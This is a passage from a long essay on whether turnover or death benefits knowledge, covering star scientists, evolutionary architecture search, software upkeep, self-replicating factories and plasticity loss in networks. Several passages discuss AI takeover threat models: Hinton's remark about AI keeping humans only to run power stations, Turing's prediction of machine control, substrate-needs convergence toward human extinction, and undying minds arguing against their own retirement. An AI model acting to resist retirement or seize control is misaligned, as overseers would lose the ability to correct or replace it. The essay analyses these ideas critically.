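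It is unclear whether science as a whole gained. In the 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published version is more cautious. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows what that work would have been worth. The researchers also excluded the star's own papers so that the death would not automatically lower the totals. This is sensible for measuring how others respond, but it means that the 5% leaves out everything the star would have gone on to write. In *Lost voices*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder (2015) makes the same point about early deaths in general, that we also lose the science those people would have done.

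The collaborators' losses are better established. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 stars who died early and unexpectedly. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. This drop is smaller than the 20.7% because it covers all of the co-authors' papers, not just those in the star's subfield. An early version of the study followed 8,220 co-authors, and MIT News reported that the decline was sharper for those whose subjects overlapped more with the star's. Physical distance mattered less. The co-authors had apparently lost a source of ideas they could not replace, even though the star's papers were still available.

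Together, the studies suggest that an eminent scientist's death causes a loss and also makes room for others. They don't show that the loss is necessary to make that room.

### Search programs that discard the oldest

The same question comes up in computer science, where researchers can run the experiment both ways. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to design neural networks for recognising images. The algorithm keeps a population of designs and repeatedly makes altered copies of the good ones.

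Their program starts with 100 random designs, each of which it trains and scores. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Pick 25 designs from the population at random and choose the one with the highest score as the parent.
2. Copy the parent with one small random change, for example swapping one operation for another.
3. Train the new design from scratch, score it and add it to the population.
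4. Remove the oldest design, however good it is.

The usual method differs only in the last step, where it removes the worst design in the sample. Removing the oldest design, even when it is the best, can help because the scores are noisy. Training the same design twice gives slightly different results, so some mediocre designs score well by luck.

Under the usual method, the best-scoring design in a population of 100 appears in about 22% of random samples of 25 and wins whenever it does. Even if its score was lucky, it will be the parent of about 22% of all new designs for thousands of cycles, as long as nothing beats that score. If the program instead removes the oldest design each cycle, the lucky design lasts 100 cycles and has about 22 children. Those children are trained from scratch and scored separately. A design can then last only if it is passed down from parent to child and scores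 well again each time, which rarely happens by luck.

In small experiments, Real and colleagues compared removing the oldest with removing the worst in five settings. Removing the oldest did significantly better in all but one, where the runs were extremely short. In the two settings with the largest range of possible designs, every run that removed the oldest beat every run that removed the worst. Three full-size runs also favored removing the oldest.

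They also tested the explanation about luck on a toy problem. The program had to find a string of zeros, and its score was the fraction of digits that were zero, plus a little random noise, about as much as in real training. On short strings the two methods did about equally well, but on longer strings removing the oldest worked better. The researchers call this circumstantial evidence and leave a proper test to others.

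The full search trained 20,000 networks over about a week on 450 processors. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with 82.7% for an earlier machine-designed network of about the same size. A much larger version reached 83.9%, a record at the time. Ageing does not fully explain these results, since a search by reinforcement learning, in which a controller network learns from reward to propose better designs, ended with similar accuracy without ageing.

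The program also keeps a history of every design it has tried, and at the end it returns the best of them, even if it removed that design long ago. Removal only stops a design from being used to make new ones.

### Programmed death

Most biologists think death itself is not useful enough for evolution to favour it. An animal that lives longer can leave more offspring, so a gene that causes death at a set age should disappear. The standard explanation of ageing is that few wild animals reach old age, so natural selection does little to remove faults that appear late in life.

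Justin Werfel, Donald Ingber and Yaneer Bar-Yam challenged this in *Programed Death is Favored by Natural Selection in Spatial Systems* (2015). Their model is a grid on which each square is bare, contains food, or contains food and an animal living on it. Food spreads slowly into neighbouring bare squares. Animals place offspring on neighbouring squares that have food, and sometimes use up the food on their own square, leaving it bare. Each animal also inherits a chance of dying and leaving its food to others, which mutations can raise or lower.

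Evolution does not reduce the chance of dying to zero, even though animals that never die of their own accord do well at first. They fill their neighbourhood and then strip it of food, leaving their descendants nowhere to go. Lineages whose members die sooner leave food around them, so they last longer and prevail over many generations.

The result depends on animals having their offspring nearby, so that a lineage that overeats leaves the damage to its own descendants. If offspring could land anywhere on the grid, everyone would share the damage equally, and living longer would again be an advantage. The animals must also be able to use up their food faster than it grows back. Werfel and colleagues found that the result survived many changes to the model, and they suggest that selection for shorter lives may be common in nature, though a simulation can show only that it is possible.

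The model doesn't include knowledge, so it can't show that death helps anyone learn. It is still relevant to machines that compete for electricity and chips, because an old program that keeps running takes up hardware that a better one could use.

### Turnover without loss

Much of the benefit in these cases comes from variety, open positions or retesting something that did well once. A system that does not die might get all of these without discarding anything. It could stop an old program and store its weights, move its experts to new subjects every few years, or train new networks alongside the old ones and compare them.

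This reply fully addresses regularized evolution, which already works this way. A program could also get some of the same protection by periodically retraining its old designs and replacing their scores.

The same argument applies to Henrich's model. A system that can copy exactly can also make altered copies and keep the original in case they all turn out worse, which removes the loss and leaves the improvement. The difficulty is judging which copy is better. A system that always keeps the highest score it has seen will gradually fill up with copies that scored well by luck, so it also needs to retest them.

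In Werfel's model, an animal's death matters because the animal stops eating. A suspended program uses no processors, and storing its weights takes a tiny fraction of the resources needed to run them. Suspending a program would therefore free nearly as many resources as deleting it. But a program that kept running while others were suspended, or its owner, would gain at everyone else's expense, just as a long-lived animal does when its offspring can settle anywhere.

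In the studies of star scientists, the outsiders who entered a dead star's field were mostly experienced researchers from other fields, so the field needed an opening more than a new generation. The star's retirement might have opened the field just as well. Ideally, the retired star would still answer questions, and collaborators would not lose 5 to 8% of their published output. But outsiders seem to have stayed away because the star was present, and close collaborators could keep a field closed even after the star died. A retired expert whom everyone can still consult, and who never gets tired or forgetful, might discourage newcomers just as much. Some groups would probably have to work without the old expert for a while and do worse at first.

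Fresh starts have the same problem. If Planck and Fleck are right that a mind can get stuck in a system of ideas, a newcomer is useful partly because of what they haven't learned. A new network that begins with everything its predecessor knew will probably inherit its mistakes too, while one that begins with less needs time and computing power to relearn the rest. This relearning is Jones's burden of knowledge, and storing the old knowledge doesn't remove it. Machines can greatly reduce it, because one newcomer can do the learning and then be copied. How often they would need a newcomer depends on whether networks get stuck at all.

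Finally, if minds do not die, somebody has to retire the old ones. With people, death does this without anyone having to decide. AI companies can retire their models because they own them, but Turing expected the machines to take control. If undying minds governed themselves, those with the longest records would probably have the most say over who should retire, and they would often have good arguments for staying.

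## The view that upkeep and dependence on industry set the limit

A digital mind may survive the loss of any one machine, but it always needs working chips and storage, electricity to run them and cooling to stop them overheating. This equipment fails or goes out of date within years. Replacing it takes chip factories, which need precise tools, very pure chemicals and steady power. Supplying those takes mines, refineries, a grid and a great many skilled people. On this view, the mind depends on an economy it does not run, and that economy limits how far it can develop, however long it lasts.

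Hinton accepts that digital intelligence would depend on people at first, but suggests the dependence may be temporary. At a conference in May 2023, he said that it "may keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running", but that after that, maybe it would not, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

People also depend on industry, but they can survive with much less of it. A few dozen people with stone tools can feed themselves and raise children who will do the same. Minds that run on chips could keep running on spare parts for some years, but after that they would need a semiconductor industry.

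A digital mind can depend on people for upkeep and still have power over them. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on digital minds, people will keep supplying the chips in their own interest, and may find it very hard to stop. Butler made a similar point in his 1863 letter, writing that more people every day spend their lives tending machines. Dependence is therefore a better argument against machines getting rid of people than against machines taking control, and Turing predicted only that they would take control.

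### The energy price of exact copying

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains, and a large model needs several of them. Part of the extra power is used to keep the computation exact, which makes it possible to copy the model.

A digital circuit represents each bit by a voltage that must be clearly high or clearly low. Engineers leave a wide margin between the two levels because transistors vary and heat makes voltages fluctuate. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage would therefore save three-quarters of that energy, but some transistors would start to respond incorrectly to their inputs. Which transistors failed would vary from chip to chip, so the same weights would no longer give the same results on every chip.

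Digital multiplication is also laborious. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a simple digital circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes 256 small operations, and then adds up the results. An analog circuit can multiply in a single step. The current through a component equals the voltage across it times its conductance (how easily it lets current through). If the voltage represents an input and the conductance represents a weight, the current represents their product. Joining many such components to one wire adds their currents, which gives the weighted sum a neural network needs. But manufacturers can't make conductances exactly alike, so such a circuit does what Hinton calls mortal computation.

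Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, argue that AI research may have to move in this direction to reach general intelligence. They begin their energy argument with Landauer's principle, a law of physics that gives the least energy it takes to erase one bit:

E = k_B T ln 2

T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The law applies to both brains and chips, so neither has an advantage under it.

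An ordinary computer stores weights in memory and must move them to a processor to use them. Ororbia and Friston's stronger argument is that, when the memory is on a separate chip, this transfer uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself. A component that both stores a weight and multiplies by it avoids the transfer.

If moving the data takes 100 units of energy and the arithmetic takes 1, eliminating the movement saves 99% of the energy. Digital systems can get much of that saving by fetching each weight once and using it for many conversations at the same time. With 100 conversations, the arithmetic takes 100 units and the movement still takes 100, so eliminating the movement would save only half. The chip can share the fetch because all the conversations use the same weights, so copying recovers some of the energy it requires.

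Engineers can also put digital arithmetic inside or beside the memory and keep the weights copyable. Much of the energy case for mortal hardware is therefore an argument for a better layout. Mortality itself removes only the need for the wide voltage margins, long multiplications and precise manufacture that exact computation requires.

Ororbia and Friston also argue that intelligence grows out of the effort to stay alive. Living things repair themselves and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings, and knowing they will die pushes people to teach and leave something behind. This may well describe how minds evolved, but it doesn't show that a mind must be inseparable from its hardware. A robot that must keep its battery charged and its joints working has something to lose even if somebody has backed up its weights.

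They concede that mortal programs might be brittle and that nobody could copy them to other machines. The second concession is expensive, because every mortal device has to do its own learning. Ororbia and Friston cite 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as bringing up about 370 brains. Anyone who needs more than 370 trained minds would therefore spend less energy on learning by training one digital mind and copying it. (The comparison is very rough, since GPT-3 and a 20-year-old know different things.)

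Running the copies takes additional energy. Mortal hardware makes most sense for a device that learns a little and then runs for years on a small battery, such as a hearing aid, while copying makes most sense where learning is expensive and many people want the result. The energy needed for exact copies costs money, but a rich enough owner can pay for it.

### Software that nobody lets die

Programs don't wear out, but the computer scientist Meir Lehman proposed in 1980 that a program in use has to keep changing or it becomes "progressively less useful" (quoted in Treude, 2026, *Disposable Implementations*). He was writing about programs that deal with the outside world. A payroll system, for example, is wrong as soon as the tax rules change, whereas a program that computes square roots can stay the same forever. Another of his laws holds that a program grows more complex as people change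 it, unless somebody works to keep it simple. Programmers call the result technical debt, because a shortcut that saves time today takes more time later.

The American federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. An earlier GAO report, *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, lists the 11 systems that most need replacing. They are between 23 and 60 years old, and seven have known security weaknesses. The two Treasury systems on the list run on COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain.

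The 80% figure exaggerates the burden of age because it includes electricity, licences and support staff, which a new system would also need. GAO doesn't know how much of the money goes on outdated systems because agencies don't have to report it. Replacing old systems has not been an easy solution, though. By June 2025 a federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 modernisation projects. Of these, 24 expected to save a total of $1.06 billion but had so far saved $13.5 million. GAO does not find this surprising, since nearly all the savings are due in 2027 or later. But of the six finished projects that had promised savings, four had missed their targets or were on course to miss them.

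Old code is hard to replace partly because it can contain knowledge that exists nowhere else. Treude imagines a payment service that retries failed transactions in a particular way because of some incident years ago. No document mentions this behavior and no test checks it, so a replacement could pass every test and still leave it out. The old program has accumulated both abilities and liabilities, and it may be very hard to tell which lines contain which.

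AI coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, could make maintenance much cheaper, but they could also make code messy faster than people can. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 real Python projects. For the second and third changes, each agent did the same task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own.

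Across 1,996 such pairs, agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when building on their own work, and 14 points less often when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9% of tasks that began this way ended with every test passing. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the agent had not already solved the next task by accident.

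This is fairly good news for AI maintenance. The agents' code was apparently no harder to build on than people's code, as long as it worked. The agents also never saw the tests, so a company with good tests could catch many of these mistakes before they spread. But there were only three changes, and the growing complexity Lehman described might take hundreds to show. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) uses the term "agentic entropy" for the gradual drift of code away from its intended design as agents make quick changes without seeing the whole system, but so far this is more a concept than a measurement. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to measure it by having agents redo past fixes to open-source projects and comparing how debt builds up from release to release. They have not yet reported results.

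Treude considers the more radical option of not maintaining code at all. Whenever something needs to change, agents would discard the program and write a new one from its requirements, tests and records. This would eliminate the technical debt in the old code. In one trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times, and all three versions passed the 37 checks. However, the records and checks it used totaled 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module, and somebody has to keep them up to date. In a larger case, agents replaced 86 connected services with a single program, but they used the old code as the specification, including its bugs.

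AI companies already do something similar with neural networks. They usually train a new model and retire the old one rather than patch one set of weights for decades. This stops clutter from building up in the weights, though the training data and the code around the model still need upkeep. It carries the same risk as rewriting the payment service, because the new model may lack an ability that the old one had and nobody thought to test.

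### Closure

If upkeep is the limit, machines could escape it by maintaining themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a NASA study from the summer of 1980, describes a proposed 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, meant to build copies of itself from lunar soil. It would mine and refine the soil, make parts, and assemble them to expand the factory.

The team worried most about closure, or how much of what the factory needs it can supply for itself. Their long list of questions included whether the system could mine every mineral it uses, make every part and repair every subsystem, and whether it could do so fast enough and in large enough quantities. Whenever the answer was no, the designers would add a machine to fill the gap and then ask all the questions again, since the new machine would need parts too.

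They quantified closure for raw materials. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so at the team's assumed 93% extraction rate, producing a kilogram of iron takes about 8 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a kilogram of copper takes about 75 tons. A machine that was just 1% copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine for the copper alone.

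| Mix of materials | Number of elements | Soil per kg of output for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average non-fuel resource use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases the factory could reach 90% closure with at most 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output. Nearly all the effort went into the last few percent. The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95% of the factory's needs locally and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

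Measuring closure by weight makes it look easier to achieve than it is. Computer chips weigh almost nothing, but they are among the hardest things to make, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A factory could be 99% closed by weight and still be unable to replace the processors that a digital mind runs on.

### A ceiling or a speed limit

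Whether missing parts stop growth or only slow it depends on who supplies them. Suppose that machines make a share c of their own mass, that outsiders supply up to V tons a year of everything else, and that a share δ of the machines wears out each year. The outside supply is then enough to build V/(1 − c) tons of machines a year. The stock stops growing when all of this goes on replacing worn-out machines, which happens at

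K = V / ((1 − c) δ)

If outsiders supply 1,000 tons a year and closure is 95%, the machines can build 20,000 tons a year. If 20% of the machines wear out each year, their stock settles at 100,000 tons. At 99% closure, it settles at 500,000 tons. At 100% closure, outside supply no longer limits the stock, though energy and materials would still run short eventually.

This assumes that the outside supply is fixed. If it grows by 3% a year along with the human economy, the ceiling rises by 3% a year too. The machines can grow faster than that for a while, but as long as closure is incomplete, they can't outpace the outside supply in the long run. The same reasoning applies if V is the number of repairs that human technicians can do in a year.

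The weakness of the dependence argument is that c can change. A scarcity of imported parts is a strong reason to find substitutes or learn to make the parts. The world economy already has almost complete closure, since it imports little except sunlight. NASA's team described an industrial nation as a self-replicating organism made up of people and machines. Machines would need to take over the work that people now do in an existing self-sufficient industry, rather than invent a new one.

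### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that machines will take over the work people do in industry, and that growth will then speed up. A new factory today needs more workers, but if robots can do the work, factories can build the robots they need. Robots also get cheaper and better as production grows, so each doubling of production can come sooner than the last.

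Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* First AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots without help, and finally machines build things atom by atom. The first phase is relevant to Hinton's remark about power stations. A digital mind would not need robots to run the economy if people were willing to follow its instructions, but it would still depend on them.

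Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output eventually doubling every week. The path from yearly to weekly doubling depends heavily on how quickly robots improve. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

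Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots doubles, later doublings take six months, then three, and so on. After about two years there are 64 times as many robots, and they double in less than a week. If the growth rate doubles only once for every five doublings of the robots, reaching the same speed takes almost ten years, and by then there would be about a billion times as many robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A billion times that is 16 trillion, or about 2,000 for every person alive. Something would run out before production reached that scale, so weekly doubling is much more plausible at the fast end of Davidson and Hadshar's range than at the slow end.

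Energy might also slow growth. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a factory running on solar panels has to wait for the panels to produce the energy needed to make more of them. If a panel takes a year to produce as much energy as went into making it, and all of its output goes into new panels, the number of panels doubles about every eight months. For the number to double every week, a panel would have to produce that energy in ten days. A different source of energy might remove this limit on speed.

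So far, people are building the robots. Epoch AI estimates that production of humanoids is doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Production of robotic arms is about 570,000 a year and is doubling only every eight years. In the most comparable cases, emergencies such as the Second World War made production grow about 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. All of Epoch AI's estimates assume ordinary human managers and factory workers, so a self-sustaining robot industry might behave quite differently.

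Production figures are also a poor guide to repair, which is usually harder to automate than assembly. On an assembly line the same part arrives in the same place thousands of times, whereas a repairer may face a fault nobody has seen before, behind a panel that wasn't designed for a robot to open. Data centres should be among the easier places to start, because technicians often replace faulty parts instead of mending them, and owners could redesign the racks to suit robots. Chip factories and power stations contain much more varied equipment.

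Repair robots need repair too, but they can repair each other. If a robot needs one hour of robot repair for every ten hours it works, a tenth of the robots' time goes to repairing each other and the rest is free for other work. Rare faults that only a person can fix are a more serious problem. If robots do 99% of repairs, the machines still depend on people for the last 1%, and the formula for the ceiling applies again.

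### What upkeep might do to the machines

Some writers think that machines could achieve full closure and that this would be a catastrophe. Remmelt Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* presents the researcher Forrest Landry's argument for substrate-needs convergence. Like the dependence argument, it starts from the fact that hardware wears out, so a self-sufficient AI has to make its own replacement parts. That takes mines, chemical plants and factories, all of which change their surroundings. Some parts and programs will happen to change the surroundings in ways that help produce more of the same kind, and these will become more common whether or not anybody intended it.

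Ellen argues that no control system could detect and correct all of these effects. Hardware can work in conditions that would kill people, so the planet would gradually become better for machines and worse for humans until they died out. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts explaining the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

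One commenter replied to Ellen that deliberate engineering works much faster than natural selection. Copies of an AI could also check each other with checksums (short codes computed from a file, which change if the file does) and shut down any corrupted copy. Or the AI could put most of its industry on uninhabited planets. Ellen answered that methods for catching a flipped bit don't work for a virus, a network's false beliefs or the combined side effects of thousands of factories. Worse, removing every fault the AI can detect leaves the undetectable ones free to spread.

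Ellen is right that a checksum shows only that a copy matches the original, which may be flawed. But exact copying still removes much of the variation that selection needs, as it did in Henrich's model of toolmaking. The remaining variation would come mainly from new hardware, new designs and newly trained networks.

The argument is weakest where it moves from effects that nobody fully controls to effects that kill everyone. An uncontrolled effect may be small or harmless. In the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, another reader accepted that the scenario was plausible but asked why it had to happen, given that machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen supports the 500-year figure with reasons why selection among machines might be quick, such as hardware that takes months instead of decades to reproduce, but these reasons don't establish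 a particular number of years.

It is easier to believe the milder view that upkeep costs affect which machines survive, even when upkeep doesn't limit their number. Anthropic retires old models partly because of their cost, so a model that is cheap to run is presumably more likely to stay in service than an expensive one that is slightly wiser.

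## Whether a neural network can go on learning without being restarted

Turing's machine could learn for as long as it ran, because it could always add another line to the list that served as its memory. A neural network has a fixed number of weights, and learning something new changes the same weights that store what it learned before. This can cause two problems. In catastrophic forgetting, the network loses old material as it learns new material. In loss of plasticity, it learns new material more slowly or less well than it once would have, even if it retains the old.

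Forgetting is the less serious problem for a machine that people can copy. A checkpoint saved before the network was trained on Spanish still contains its French, and the owner can run whichever copy suits the job. Networks also sometimes retain more than their accuracy suggests. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that part of the lost accuracy was recoverable for all four incremental-learning methods it tested. The network had kept much of the relevant information, but its final layer no longer turned it into the right answers.

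Loss of plasticity threatens Turing's argument more directly, because a mind that runs for a thousand years but stops learning after fifty does not accumulate much.

### Networks that get worse at learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses. For each task, the researchers trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 photographs, then tested it on 200 new ones. Because later tasks were no harder than earlier ones and the researchers never retested old tasks, falling scores meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

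The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and adds up weighted pixels. With some settings they did worse than the linear network.

A second experiment compared a network that kept training as new pictures were added with a fresh network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The researchers started with five categories of picture and added five more at a time until there were 100, keeping all the old pictures in the training set. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it began to lose plasticity after 40 categories, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

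The problem can appear even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant learning to walk by trial and reward on an unchanging floor improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt.

Inside the declining networks, many units (the neuron-like elements that make up each layer) had gone almost silent or had come to duplicate each other. A new network starts with random weights, which give its units plenty of variety, and training seems to use this variety up. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting some back. It gives every unit a usefulness score u and updates it at each step:

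u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Here h is the unit's output and the w's are the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit scores low if its output is near zero or its outgoing weights are small. Every so often the program resets the lowest-scoring unit, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. The zero weights keep the reset unit from disturbing the network's answers, but they also make its score start at zero, so the program protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates.

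In the 100-category experiment, the program replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. Over the experiment's roughly one million updates, that came to about 5,000 replacements in the layer, perhaps often of the same few units. With this turnover, the experienced network did not fall behind the fresh one. Continual backpropagation preserves variety by discarding the least useful units and protecting the youngest. This is nearly the opposite of the evolutionary search's method of discarding the oldest designs.

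Randomly replacing units seems to be necessary for continued learning in some settings and not in others. Dohare and colleagues conclude that a network needs a continuing source of randomness to keep learning, but their own results don't entirely support this. On the ImageNet pairs, a standard technique called L2 regularization, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks without any random replacement. In the 100-category experiment, the network declined even though it used L2 regularization.

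### Whether size helps

These networks were small, and none of them handled language. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports a similar test on language models at Zyphra, an AI company in San Francisco. The researchers trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights, excluding the table that converts word-pieces into numbers).

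The researchers trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, using 5 billion tokens (word-pieces) of each, so a full cycle took 40 billion. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy and began the next cycle with the original, which had not been trained on any Vietnamese.

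In the larger models, learning other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. But in every model, further training eventually made it harder. The researchers call the point where this decline begins the onset of plasticity loss. To locate it, they ran extra Vietnamese tests within cycles and smoothed the results.

| Parameters | Onset (number of 5-billion-token tasks) | Tokens read by then | Onset given by the fitted formula |
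|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

The formula is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where T is the onset in tasks and P is the number of parameters. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the size of a model delays the onset by a factor of about 1.77 instead of 2. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size has diminishing returns and cannot solve the problem alone.

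The evidence for diminishing returns is weak. The exponent has a standard error of about 0.10, and a value of 1, which would mean no diminishing returns, is within two standard errors of the estimate. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the curve, explaining 89.1% of the variation compared with 89.7%. The straight line does clearly worse when the researchers predict each model from the other seven, but most of the difference comes from the largest model, so one more large model could change the result. A line through the seven smaller models predicts an onset of about 197 tasks for the largest, but the actual onset was 118.

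The exact exponent hardly matters for a mind that is supposed to learn forever, because every model of a fixed size eventually reaches its onset whether the exponent is 0.83 or 1.

The onset is the point at which the model is best at picking up Vietnamese, not the point at which it stops learning. The 27-million-parameter model passed it at 80 billion tokens but did not fall back to its first-cycle performance until 320 billion. The effects are also small. The largest model's best improvement was a little over 1.5%, while the choice of which language came just before the test could change a small model's score by 1 or 2%. These percentages compare each model with itself earlier in training, not with a new network, so a model well past its onset might still learn Vietnamese faster than one starting from scratch.

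As with the ant, the problem did not depend on switching tasks. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, which is closer to how companies train their models.

### How far this reaches towards the largest models

The closest evidence from larger models is about fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then did 2 to 3% worse on some tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see this in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

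Both results fit the Zyphra formula, which puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. But Springer and colleagues were partly measuring something closer to forgetting. They say the damage occurs because long training makes weights fragile, so fine-tuning destroys more of what the model already knew. When they taught the same model to handle images, it learned the new skill as well as ever, but some older skills got worse.

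For a network with a trillion connections, the size Hinton uses in his comparison with human speech, the formula gives an onset of about 540 trillion tokens. This extrapolates beyond the data by a factor of 3,000. Changing the exponent by one standard error either way, with the fit held fixed at the middle of the data, gives a range of about 190 trillion to 1,500 trillion. Springer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter for efficient training, which would be 20 trillion here. If the formula is even roughly right, a model that size would finish ordinary training with most of its plasticity left.

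Small models trained on a lot of text, however, can pass the onset predicted by the formula. For Llama-3-8B, the formula predicts onset at around 10 trillion tokens, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion. Developers have still fine-tuned it for many purposes.

Pooling could make wear begin sooner. If 10,000 copies of a billion-parameter network each learned from a million tokens a day and merged what they learned, their shared weights would be trained on 10 billion tokens a day, or 1.8 trillion in six months. This assumes that wear depends on the number of tokens. If it depends on the number of updates instead, pooling might do no harm, because the copies average their changes into a single update.

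A network's ability to keep learning clearly depends on more than how much text it has trained on. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a decline after only about 100 million tokens, a fiftieth of one task in the Zyphra study, when all the training text came from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Later checkpoints were slower to learn mathematics, programming and general question-answering, but no slower to learn more biomedical text.

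Ren and colleagues trace much of this to the readout, the final layer that turns the network's internal activity into a score for each possible next token. During training, corrections travel backwards from the output through this layer to the rest of the network. Long training on one subject changes the readout so that it passes on corrections for other subjects only weakly. Restoring the original readout brought back part of the network's ability to learn, and it helped more when the readout had degraded more (rank correlation 0.83). They present this as a test of the cause, not a cure, because they did not try to preserve what the network had learned in the meantime.

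*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) instead locates the damage in the attention weights, which determine how much a model uses each earlier word. It reports that in all five trials, restoring only these weights revived a model that had stopped learning. It also finds that a model with 410 million parameters loses plasticity more slowly than one with 70 million. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that more than 95% of the units in one layer of their 53-million-parameter model were dormant, but dormancy did not keep rising in their 12-million-parameter model, which declined the most. Different networks may lose plasticity through damage to different parts.

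### Early habits

A related problem is primacy bias, in which what a network learns first tends to impair what it learns later. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They let the robot take 100 steps, trained its network 100,000 times on those steps, and then let it continue normally. Almost a million steps later, the network still hadn't recovered.

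Their next experiment is more informative about restarts. They trained a network too hard on its own experience, with nine updates for each step the robot took, and it performed badly. They then gave a new network all of the first one's recorded experience, and it soon performed almost as well as possible. The first network had collected the experience it needed but could no longer learn from it.

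Nikishin and colleagues therefore suggest periodically resetting the last few layers, or the whole network if it is very small, while keeping the records. This raised scores by about a quarter on 26 Atari games and by about a third on simulated-robot tasks. After a reset, the network usually regained its old level within a few thousand steps, and on some tasks it then exceeded that level. Erasing the records too seriously hurt performance.

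Larger networks seem to recover better from unhelpful early training. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained simple image networks on pictures with random labels and then on correctly labelled ones. The small networks never fully recovered, while the largest did almost as well as if it had trained only on correct labels. But the problem persisted in language models with 100 million to a billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of their training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models trained on English from the start.

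Some of that gap may exist because the models that started with English were also trained on much more of it. Harwani and Zheng say that each half of the training was long enough for learning to mostly level off. They also trained larger models on more data, so the billion-parameter model had more to fit into its extra weights.

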